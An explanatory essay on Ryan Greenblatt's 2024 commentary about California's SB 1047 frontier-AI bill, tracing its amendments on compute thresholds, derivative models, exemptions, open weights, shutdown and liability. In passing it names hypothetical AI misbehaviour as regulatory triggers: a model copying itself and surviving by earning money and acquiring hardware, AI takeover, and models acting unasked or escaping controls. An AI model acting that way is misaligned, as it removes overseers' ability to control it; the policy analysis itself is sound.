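# Ryan Greenblatt's "Thoughts on SB-1047" and the California frontier AI bill

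## The essay and the bill it judged

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to stop the most expensive AI models from causing catastrophes. Its full title was the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act". Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required a company training one of these models to write a safety plan before training began, test the model for dangerous abilities, and be able to shut it down.

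Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published *Thoughts on SB-1047* on 30 May 2024, about halfway through the bill's life. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people concerned about AI risk discuss their work. It called the bill "pretty good and reasonable" and asked for specific changes. The essay is useful because Greenblatt went through the bill in roughly the order a developer would have had to, then set out the beliefs his support depended on. It is also easy to misread, because the legislature kept rewriting the bill after he published the essay.

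### The harms and the models

The bill aimed to prevent what it called "critical harm". In the version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), this includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also includes harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity also count. The definitions give no number for "mass casualties".

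The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. Wiener explained why in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published ten days before Greenblatt's essay. Anyone can find out how to make a bomb with a search engine, he wrote, and that is very different from using AI to design a new biological weapon and a plan for deploying it. Bias, deepfakes and lost jobs were outside the bill's purpose.

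Developers cannot be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the bill used the amount of computing as a first filter. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP over the whole of training, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach the threshold. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the maximum.

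A model above the threshold was a "covered model", and the bill's duties could apply to its developer. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, his office said in the press release *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that such a model would cost over $100 million and be substantially more powerful than any system then in existence. The text Greenblatt read used a separate term, "hazardous capability", for the ability to enable harm on the scale the bill set out to prevent, so a model could be covered without being considered dangerous under the bill.

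Open-weight models come up throughout the dispute. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. In 2024 most people called these open-weight models "open source". Outside researchers and small companies rely on them because they can study and adapt them freely. They pose a problem for a law about catastrophes because a user can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the weights back.

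### Why a state bill became a national argument

State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, most of them about particular uses of AI. In June, MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* counted 643 AI bills in 45 states and said the industry had watched SB 1047 most closely because it regulated the making of the models themselves. A state can limit a rule about AI in hiring to its own employers, but a rule about how a company trains a model affects a product that people use everywhere, and much of the American AI industry is in California.

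Congress had passed nothing comparable. Wiener's office called it "paralyzed" and argued that California had to act in its place. MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development* notes that the bill took its computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. California had also been the first state to pass a comprehensive privacy law, and people on both sides thought SB 1047 could become the model for other states or the country.

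The bill's three sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited researchers in machine learning, backed it from the day it was announced. A later letter of support, reported by TIME, described it as "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the risk. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it, and some of the companies it would have regulated eventually did too. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener in August to oppose the bill while restating its support for federal regulation. The same month, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, warned in a letter posted by the committee's Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold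 models from California. She pointed to Meta's decision not to release some of its systems in Europe. Open-weight models were the most contentious issue. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill would ban no existing open-source model, but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out.

By May much of this argument was taking place on social media, some of it inaccurate, and Wiener replied with an open letter. He wrote that the bill would not ban any models, require a licence, allow private lawsuits or send anyone to prison for training or releasing a model. The first claim was slightly overstated, because even the later, milder text that went to the governor forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But Wiener was right that the bill mostly required testing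 and precautions, and he invited people to send him better wording.

### What Greenblatt did and what he concluded

Greenblatt's essay came out in the middle of that quarrel, and he seems to have written it partly to establish what the bill would do. He said it took about four hours, including reading the bill, writing and editing, and warned that he might have missed things. He also used other people's summaries and corrected his understanding when commenters pushed back. One of the summaries was by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who said in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that even a relatively short bill takes close reading and that his own post probably contained mistakes. Greenblatt wrote in his own name and said the opinions were not his employer's. He is not a lawyer, and he noted his "limited understanding" of the law when he discussed liability.

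The essay is one informed person's careful reading of the bill, done in an afternoon. It deserves the most weight on technical questions, such as whether a computing threshold covers the right models or how a developer could show that a model is harmless. It deserves less weight on how courts and officials would behave, which Greenblatt treated as an open question.

Greenblatt supported the bill on two conditions. The first was that it properly define a derivative model, meaning one made by modifying or further training an existing model. The version he reviewed placed no duties on the makers of derivative models and set no limit on how much further training a derivative could receive. He asked what would stop a developer from taking an existing model, training it for ten times as long and calling the result a derivative. The original developer could also end up responsible for a model that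 somebody else had mostly built. He expected courts to sort this out sensibly but thought the bill should fix it. He called his other proposals "nice to have".

The second condition was reasonable enforcement, which no wording could guarantee. He worried that officials might apply the bill far more restrictively than its drafters intended, or that developers might test poorly for dangerous abilities and get away with it.

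The most heated dispute was over the open release of model weights, and Greenblatt took a position between the two sides. He wrote that the claim that the bill banned open release of every model above 10^26 FLOP was false, but that the bill would in effect have prevented developers from releasing the weights of models with hazardous capabilities. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff because nobody can undo a release, though he did not find the question entirely clear-cut.

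Greenblatt said that the bill would not be enough to make AI safe, even if it were enforced well on every powerful model. Still, when a reader asked him on the day of publication whether anyone should spend effort on getting it passed, he said that it seemed worthwhile.

### Which text he was judging

Greenblatt assessed an earlier version of SB 1047 than the one Newsom vetoed. *Bill Texts* (2024), from the legislation tracker LegiScan, shows that the legislature amended the bill ten times between March and August, five times before the essay and five times after it. The latest version in print when he wrote was dated 16 May.

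Wiener made the first of two rounds of changes in June. The second came from the state assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff described it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Nathan Calvin, a policy lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, described the August round in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Date of text (2024) | Version | What set it apart |
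|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Fifth amended text, the one Greenblatt read | Covered models above 10^26 FLOP, and models likely to perform as well as those; let developers of harmless models claim an exemption from most duties |
| 5 June | Sixth amended text | Added a $100 million cost test, dropped the performance rule, and limited derivative models to 25% of the original model's computing power |
| 20 June | Seventh amended text | Removed the exemption |
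| 19 August | Ninth amended text | Changed the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and scrapped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division |
| 3 September | Enrolled text, presented to the governor on 9 September | Final wording; kept the cost test and the "reasonable care" standard |

The first of Greenblatt's two conditions was therefore largely met within a week of his setting it, but there is no reason to credit the essay. Wiener had already written on 20 May that he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models, and Mowshowitz and others had raised the same problem before Greenblatt did.

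Other amendments moved the bill away from what Greenblatt had endorsed. On 23 July he posted a comment regretting the loss of the exemption, known as the limited duty exemption. He said he was now less certain that the bill was good, though he still expected it to be "net positive". He also added a correction near the top of the essay, which otherwise judges the May text. The essay and the comment both predate the August amendments. When the bill reached Newsom's desk, it no longer contained the performance rule, the exemption or the Frontier Model Division, so Greenblatt's praise and complaints about them don't apply to the final text.

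A second LessWrong essay with a nearly identical title adds to the confusion. The AI researcher Leo Gao, who posts as leogao, published *My takes on SB-1047* (2024) on 9 September, the day the bill went to the governor. Gao was writing about the final version, after deciding to sign a letter supporting it, and found it "quite mild". The two essays reach similar conclusions about rather different versions of the bill, so a quotation from one is poor evidence of what the other's author thought.

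Through all the rewriting, the questions that a developer would have had to work through stayed in much the same order:

1. Is the model covered, given the computing power and money that its training will take?
2. If so, could it cause or enable a critical harm?
3. What tests and safeguards does it need, before training and again before release?
4. If it does harm anyway, is the developer liable, and for how much?

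## Deciding which models are covered and which count as dangerous

Greenblatt drew the May version of the bill as a flowchart with several points at which a developer could exit with no duties. He thought the bill was meant to burden only models that could cause massive harm. The computing threshold was a crude first filter, and the limited duty exemption was a second, which released covered models that looked harmless.

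Greenblatt stressed that the exemption matters in practice. He expected exemptions to be common because he thought the next models above 10^26 FLOP, such as GPT-5, probably wouldn't have hazardous capabilities.

### The computing threshold and the performance rule

A developer would first have estimated whether its planned training run would exceed 10^26 FLOP. The most advanced models of the time were trained with roughly a tenth of that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

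A smaller run could also produce a covered model. The May text included any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, on benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used to measure general performance. This rule was there because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after a little over three years a run of 10^25 FLOP would match a 2024 run of 10^26 FLOP.

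Greenblatt wanted to drop the performance rule and keep only the FLOP threshold. A single number is simpler and would cause less fear and doubt among developers. He also distrusted benchmarks, because developers can often raise a model's scores without making it more capable in general. A FLOP threshold also guarantees that covered models are expensive to train, since the price of computing falls more slowly and predictably than the amount of computing needed to reach a given level of performance.

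From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, made the related complaint that a startup that found a cheaper way to match the industry leaders would face the same regulation as they did. But it overstated the rule by describing it as similar performance on "any" of several unspecified benchmarks. The bill's text referred to benchmarks of general performance, so one unusually high score should not have been enough for a model to be covered.

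Greenblatt acknowledged that his pure FLOP threshold would miss a 10^25 FLOP model with hazardous capabilities, which better methods might one day make possible. He called this a reasonable tradeoff, but it is a large concession, because the performance rule was meant to cover such models. If legislators kept that rule, he wanted it to refer to the best performance achievable with 10^26 FLOP and 2024 methods, so that a badly trained model from 2024 couldn't set the standard.

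In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection identified the same problem and the opposite one, that 10^26 FLOP models might turn out to be harmless. Its solution was to let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

### Claiming the exemption

The exemption began as a "positive safety determination", which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* described as a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. In April the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) renamed the determination and allowed developers to make it instead of requiring them to, so claiming an exemption was optional by the time Greenblatt read the bill.

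A developer could claim an exemption before training by showing that the planned model would be weaker than an existing model that either was already exempt or was a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Greenblatt expected developers to use the noncovered comparison rarely, perhaps for a very expensive model trained on a narrow subject. The comparison with an exempt model mattered much more, because once one company had shown that a certain level of capability was safe, developers of weaker models could rely on that result. He guessed that perhaps three organisations would be far enough ahead to need their own argument that their models were safe.

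He questioned the requirement that the planned model score lower on "all benchmarks" that were relevant, because benchmark scores are noisy. Read literally, the rule would deny an exemption to a model that was worse on nineteen tests and very slightly better on one. He also asked what would happen to a developer whose exemption relied on another developer's if a court struck down the original, which the May text did not make clear.

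A frontier developer had to train under a safety and security protocol and then run the tests it had specified in advance. It could claim the exemption if the results allowed it to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. It then filed its reasons, methods and results with the planned Frontier Model Division. If it found hazardous capabilities, it had to keep its safeguards in place.

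The bill would also treat a developer that had wrongly claimed an exemption before training, in good faith, as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer had ignored foreseeable risks, meaning risks that another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised testing or standards body, had already identified.

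Greenblatt thought developers could rule out hazardous capabilities in a model like GPT-4 fairly well. He wrote that he would have opposed the bill if he had expected successful challenges to exemptions for models like that.

### Models built from other models

The May text's definition of a derivative model had a gap because it excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model, so any amount of extra training still produced a derivative.

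Greenblatt's fix was to stop treating a model as derivative once its new developer used more than 25% of the original FLOP on further training, or spent more than 25% of the original training cost on improving it. He added the cost limit to catch developers who spent heavily on data but used little extra computing, though he conceded that this might be too hard to track.

The same 25% limit would settle a second ambiguity. Under the May text, a model counted as hazardous if "posttraining modifications" could make it so. These included further training, access to tools and the removal of safeguards. Without a limit, a developer might have to show that its model would stay harmless after someone trained it for ten times as long, which is close to ruling out danger from every future model. Greenblatt proposed counting only modifications within the 25% limit, and only those possible with methods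 invented in the next two years. He would have accepted a tighter rule, such as 2% extra computing and current methods only, if politics or sensible enforcement required it. He thought a developer who could rule out danger at 2% could usually also rule it out at 25%.

On 5 June the legislature adopted a 25% limit on computing, without the cost limit. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Fix" and said it was essentially what he had suggested. Later in June a fixed limit of 3×10^25 FLOP replaced the percentage, and in August the legislature added a second condition, that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

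Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, and another company trains it further with 4×10^25. Greenblatt's computing limit would be 5×10^25 FLOP. The extra training is 20% of the original, so the model remains a derivative and the first company remains responsible for it. Under the final text, the extra training exceeds 3×10^25 FLOP, so whether the result counts as a new model depends on its cost. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented older chips. At the lower price, the second company has spent $28 million, so it has made a new covered model and takes on the duties of a developer.

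Greenblatt's cost limit also differs from the one in the bill's final text, which counted only the cost of computing. At the same price, the original training cost $140 million, so Greenblatt's limit would be $35 million. A company that spent $40 million on new data and used only 10^25 FLOP would exceed his limit but have no duties under the final text.

The two computing limits are equal for an original model of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. For a model of 10^27 FLOP, Greenblatt's limit rises to 2.5×10^26, while the final text's stays at 3×10^25, or 3% of the computing used in the original training. The fixed number therefore favored the original developers of very large models by shifting responsibility to whoever did substantial further work. It was also easier to apply, because the second company didn't need to know how much computing the first had used. Calvin noted another clarification in August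 that people who fine-tuned an open model counted only their own fine-tuning, not any done earlier by others.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the model's original training computation. Neither limit resolves this doubt. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The comparison suggests that the important changes may come long before either limit, but it is limited evidence because a change in behaviour is far short of the ability to design a weapon.

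The committee also found a loophole that Greenblatt had not mentioned. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, even when the original developer held it. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and argued that the copy was exempt. The June amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

The California Legislature's final wording defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes copies whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, which would be nearly all of them. That looks like a drafting mistake, because the original developer still had to consider fine-tuning of any size in its tests.

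### How high to set the bar for danger

The May text counted a capability as hazardous if it could enable one of several harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune the model to bring it out. Greenblatt thought this bar was probably too low and sketched a higher one, which he called "premature and half baked". Under his version, a model would be hazardous if it had more than a 10% chance of meeting any one of five conditions.

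| Subject | The bill in May 2024 | Greenblatt's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties | Lets a team of fewer than about 20 moderately competent people kill over 1 million in one incident |
| Cyberattacks | At least $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure | Makes competent attack teams more than twice as fast |
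| Acting alone | At least $500 million of damage through conduct that would be criminal in a human | Can copy itself and survive if nobody campaigns to stop it, for example by earning over $1 billion in total and acquiring hardware |
| AI research | Not listed | Makes research on AI capabilities more than twice as fast |
| Elections | Not listed | Makes swinging US elections much cheaper, for example a fifth of the cost per vote |
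| Anything else | Other threats of comparable severity | None |

Greenblatt thought AI regulation should mostly be about disasters such as the deaths of more than 100 million people or a takeover by AI, so the threshold for a dangerous model should be the point where it makes those disasters substantially more likely. A model that can help cause $500 million of damage may be well short of that. He also expected officials and companies to be cautious about what counted as hazardous, which would lower the threshold further in practice. He preferred governments to err on the side of less regulation.

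This is a good argument about the bill's purpose, but Greenblatt weakened it himself. He thought models that could cause $500 million of damage in one incident might plausibly arrive only shortly before models that could double a competent country's capacity for cyberattacks. If so, a low bar does little harm, because it takes effect only slightly early. He also accepted that caution, the difficulty of drawing a precise line and the value of preventing smaller disasters were reasons to act sooner.

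His alternative threshold is lower than the bill's in at least one respect. A model that doubled the speed of AI research would meet his test without being able to hurt anyone directly, while under the bill it would have had to fall within "other threats". Several of his conditions would also be hard to test. A commenter made this point about self-copying, and the cost of swinging a vote looks no easier to test. His change to the weapons category is the clearest improvement, because it specifies a number of casualties and the bill did not. With the 10% figure, developers would also have known how sure they had to be, although Greenblatt left it to lawyers to find equivalent legal language.

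The comparison to a world without covered models had another problem. If every covered model made every kind of work easier, a criminal's use of any of them might count. On 5 June the legislature changed the comparison to a world without non-exempt covered models, which let a developer argue that an exempt model would have helped just as much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection soon replaced this test too. It worried that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. The new text excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

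### Releasing the weights

Greenblatt used the flowchart to work out how the bill would affect open-weight release. A developer could publish the weights of any model that was noncovered, derivative or exempt. Before releasing any other model, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place against critical harm, including harm from derivatives, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Because safeguards on published weights don't last, in practice a developer could not publish a model with hazardous capabilities until the world had become robust enough that those capabilities were no longer hazardous.

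Greenblatt wrote that the bill restricted open release only for models "found to have hazardous capabilities". This slightly understates the restriction. To get the exemption, a developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities with a safety margin, so a model with ambiguous test results would also have been hard to release openly. Good tests would keep this uncertain range small, but nobody could say how large it was with the tests available in 2024. Greenblatt thought the case for restricting open weights would be notably better if the bar for danger were higher.

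From the New World argued that the definition of a derivative model singled out open source because it included any combination of a model with other software. For example, a developer might be liable if its harmless model wrote an introductory email and a criminal added a link to malware. The May text gave the developer some protection, since the harm had to be very large and significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The final text addressed this example directly by excluding cases where the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause harm.

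The newsletter also claimed that developers had to choose between risking "felony perjury" by claiming an exemption and spending months or years on compliance. Developers did have to certify an exemption under penalty of perjury, but the bill required those without one to certify their compliance every year under the same penalty, so giving up the exemption would not have avoided the risk. Perjury also requires a deliberate lie, and the bill had a separate procedure for honest mistakes.

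The fear of prosecution persisted after the exemption was removed. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng objected that developers would have to swear to the harms their models might cause when leading researchers couldn't agree on them. He acknowledged that relying on expert advice could help show that a developer had no intent to lie. The fear was exaggerated, but it was reasonable to dislike signing a sworn statement about something so uncertain. The legislature eventually gave way, and after the August amendments the bill contained only civil violations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024).

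### The end of the exemption and the $100 million test

The exemption was removed from the bill in June. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to qualify but could not train it until it had qualified. The Chamber misread the bill, since a developer could train a model under a safety protocol without an exemption, then test the finished model and claim one.

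The committee also argued, more convincingly, that the bill assumed models above the threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them entirely. Greenblatt saw the threshold as a rough filter that would catch many harmless models, and the provision as a way to exempt them.

In his comment of 23 July, Greenblatt wrote that the removal probably made compliance "notably more expensive while not improving safety". He thought a developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. But a company behind the frontier could no longer establish this before training by pointing to a stronger exempt model, and he expected its costs to rise substantially. The committee had already said, in effect, that basic risk assessments were not onerous for anyone able to spend $100 million on computing.

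That figure came from the other major change in June, which replaced the performance rule with a minimum cost.

| Text (2024) | A newly trained model was covered if it took | A fine-tuned model counted as new if it took |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | Over 10^26 FLOP, or enough to perform about as well | No limit |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing | Over 25% of the original FLOP |
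| 20 June | The same, with the FLOP figure adjustable from 2027 | At least 3×10^25 FLOP, adjustable from 2027 |
| 19 August to final | The same | At least 3×10^25 FLOP, adjustable from 2027, and over $10 million of computing |

The cost test made clear that the bill did not cover academics and small companies. MultiState reported that supporters of regulation thought the test weakened the bill's intent and longevity, and Mowshowitz wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead." As computing got cheaper, $100 million would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, and the size of the smallest covered model would gradually increase. At Clark's lower estimate, $100 million already bought about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. Better training methods would further raise the capability of the smallest covered model. If computing became half as expensive and methods four times as efficient, $100 million would buy a model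 as good as one that had previously cost $800 million.

Mowshowitz hoped in early June that this wouldn't matter much, because a developer spending $100 million in 2026 would be behind the frontier and could claim an exemption anyway. Once the exemption was removed, only the cost test protected smaller developers, and it was less precise. It excluded cheap models however dangerous they were, and applied the full set of duties to expensive ones even if they were years behind the leaders. The state could have adjusted the FLOP thresholds from 2027, but lowering the $100 million threshold would have required a new law.

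## What a developer had to do and when it was liable

Once the exemption had gone, everyone who trained a covered model faced the same duties. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer had to do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Before training, protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers with a lot of money.
2. Also before training, be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.
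3. Also before training, write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and make senior staff responsible for following it.
4. Before using or releasing the model, test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
5. Every year from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish the auditor's report, again with redactions.
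6. Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.
7. Throughout, leave employees free to report dangers to the state, and run an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

The developer had to meet most of these requirements through the protocol. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the company had met them, and describe the tests, how they allowed for later modification of the model, and when the company would shut the model down. The bill didn't specify particular tests or passing scores. Some companies already had similar documents, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) noted that sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish theirs. The bill would have made this mandatory.

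The testing duty covered internal use as well as public release. A developer had to finish the assessment before using the model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, so a company would have had to test a new model before using it to write the company's own software. The exception for evaluation allowed developers to run the model in order to test it.

An incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Examples included the theft of a model's weights, a failure of the controls on a model, and a model doing things that no user had asked for. The whistleblower rules were wider and let employees go to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it was not a covered model and the company had broken no law. The rules also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who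 worked on assessing these risks.

### What a full shutdown reached

In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and switching off every copy and derivative "controlled by a developer". A company that ran its model on its own servers would have had to be able to switch it off for all its customers, while one that had published the weights would have had to be able to switch off only its own copies. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned and sympathetic explanation of the August text, confirms that the requirement did not cover open-weight models outside the developer's control. It presumably did not cover stolen copies either, which the bill dealt with through its security and reporting duties.

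Earlier drafts were much broader. In May the definition covered all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which could be anybody. On 5 June the California Legislature narrowed this to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. That text also exempted copies obtained under a standard licence, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. The Chamber thought developers would have to build the off switch into the model itself, which would make open release difficult. Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition so that the switch could be in the hardware. The committee promised the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Even then, one line still applied to "a covered model" without specifying who controlled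 it, an omission that the final text corrected.

The bill also required anyone who ran a large computing cluster to check the identity of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model. The operator had to be able to shut down whatever those customers were running, which provided a second way to stop a model. A cluster operator could have switched off a downloaded model running on a very large rented system, but the bill did not require anyone to be able to switch off a copy on somebody's own machines.

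Mowshowitz argued in his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that the shutdown rule favored open models by giving them a special exemption, contrary to critics who said it would destroy open source. He's right about the text. He also pointed out a drawback of the exemption, which is that nobody could shut down an open model everywhere if that ever became necessary.

Greenblatt's essay never mentions the shutdown clause, so we can infer very little about his view of it from his general approval of the bill. The definition in the bill when he wrote was also far broader than the one that reached the governor.

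### Liability as Greenblatt read it

Greenblatt was interested in how heavily the bill relied on liability and on the word "reasonable". Developers would have a lot of freedom to design their own tests and protocol, but the state could penalise them if the result was unreasonable. He thought a developer that had followed a sound process could cite it as a defence, while one that had tested carelessly would be exposed to liability, because it knew its tests were poor and should have known there could be problems.

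This is a fair description of how negligence law works, but it makes the early bill sound more flexible than it was. The text of 5 June, published a week after the essay, required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which meant industry best practice and guidance from the planned Frontier Model Division and the federal standards institute NIST. A developer could choose its tests only within the limits those bodies set. Greenblatt did list the content of that guidance as an unknown.

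Greenblatt worried that officials might enforce the bill too strictly, but also that developers might win exemptions with poor tests. He wasn't sure what would count as a reasonable job of testing, whether companies would be too cautious or not cautious enough, or how sensible judges would be. He thought better testing methods would ease both worries, because a law can target models more precisely if harmless ones are easier to rule out.

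Once the bill dropped the exemption, a company could no longer earn it through poor testing, but it could still be tempted to write a weak protocol and pass its own weak tests. The final text would have required the company to publish the protocol and pay an auditor to examine its compliance, which would have made such weaknesses harder to hide.

### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

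In its July letter, Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main complaint was that the state could sue for large penalties when no harm had occurred, on the basis of standards that did not exist yet. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and the first time it applied the policy to a product launch it found many ambiguities. It expected state officials to do no better, and feared that they would lock the industry into bad practices.

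Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability.

Wiener accepted a good part of this on 15 August, when the bill passed the Appropriations Committee. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he said the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested".

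| Anthropic's request in July | The final text |
|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited the main fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk, but allowed injunctions earlier |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Did so, as one of four factors |
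| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Did so, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Did so |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing for computing and models | Did so |
| Drop identity checks on cloud computing customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Kept the wider protection |

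The legal standard also changed in August, from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Previously, the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The June text said this did not mean full or practical certainty, but the standard still concerned outcomes, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Courts would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive".

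The 5 June text let a court grant an injunction only after harm or in the face of an imminent risk, but put no such limit on fines. After changes over the summer, the final text applied the limit to fines instead of injunctions. This was clearly better for companies, since an order to fix a protocol usually costs less than a fine. But the attorney general could still have gone to court before anything had gone wrong.

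The Government Operations Agency, in place of the Frontier Model Division, would have adjusted the computing thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve all three. Developers had to "consider" the guidance but no longer had to implement it, which addresses much of Greenblatt's worry about overreach.

Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI was among the critics of the amendments. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), he called them "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for universities and open-source developers. That understates how much they reduced the powers to fine and to regulate, but he had a point about whose concerns had shaped them.

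On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new bill was halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic still disliked the early injunctions. It also worried about the audits, because auditors would have to judge compliance with the whole section, including the open-ended phrase "reasonable care". It thought the burdens would be manageable if officials were judicious, which is close to Greenblatt's condition of reasonable enforcement.

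Anthropic was harsher about the bill in 2025, when it endorsed the narrower SB 53 and wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. That description fits the early June text much better than the final one, which Anthropic itself had praised for leaving the details of the protocol to the companies.

### What "reasonable care" and "materially" would have meant

Gao's September essay is a useful guide to the final standard, though Gao is not a lawyer either. Gao checked the legal terms with a law professor that one of the bill's sponsors had recommended, and admitted that a fully independent lawyer would have been better.

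On Gao's account, reasonable care means doing the cost-benefit analysis a reasonable person would have done. Drivers could prevent nearly all accidents by never going faster than 2 miles an hour, but the law doesn't require that because the benefits of normal speed are so large. A developer also doesn't have to foresee everything. Suppose it publishes a model's weights after thorough tests show that the model can't help make a bioweapon. A few years later, someone invents a much better way of building tools around such models and uses this one to make a bioweapon. The developer would not be liable, because it could not reasonably have anticipated the breakthrough.

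Gao thought this standard was too weak to prevent AI from killing everyone, and concluded that people who opposed the bill because of the standard were overreacting.

Negligence was only half of the question. The bill counted a harm only if the model had caused it or "materially enabled" it, a test that Gao called "materially contributing" and thought less settled in law. It meant, as Gao understood it, that the harm would not have happened without the model. Gao applied this to a terrorist who uses a model to make a bioweapon:

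- If the model gives the same advice as a search engine, it doesn't count.
- If it halves the cost, it probably doesn't count, since a determined terrorist would have gone ahead anyway.
- If it cuts the cost a hundredfold, it probably does.
- If it gives advice that no human expert would have been willing to give, it probably does.

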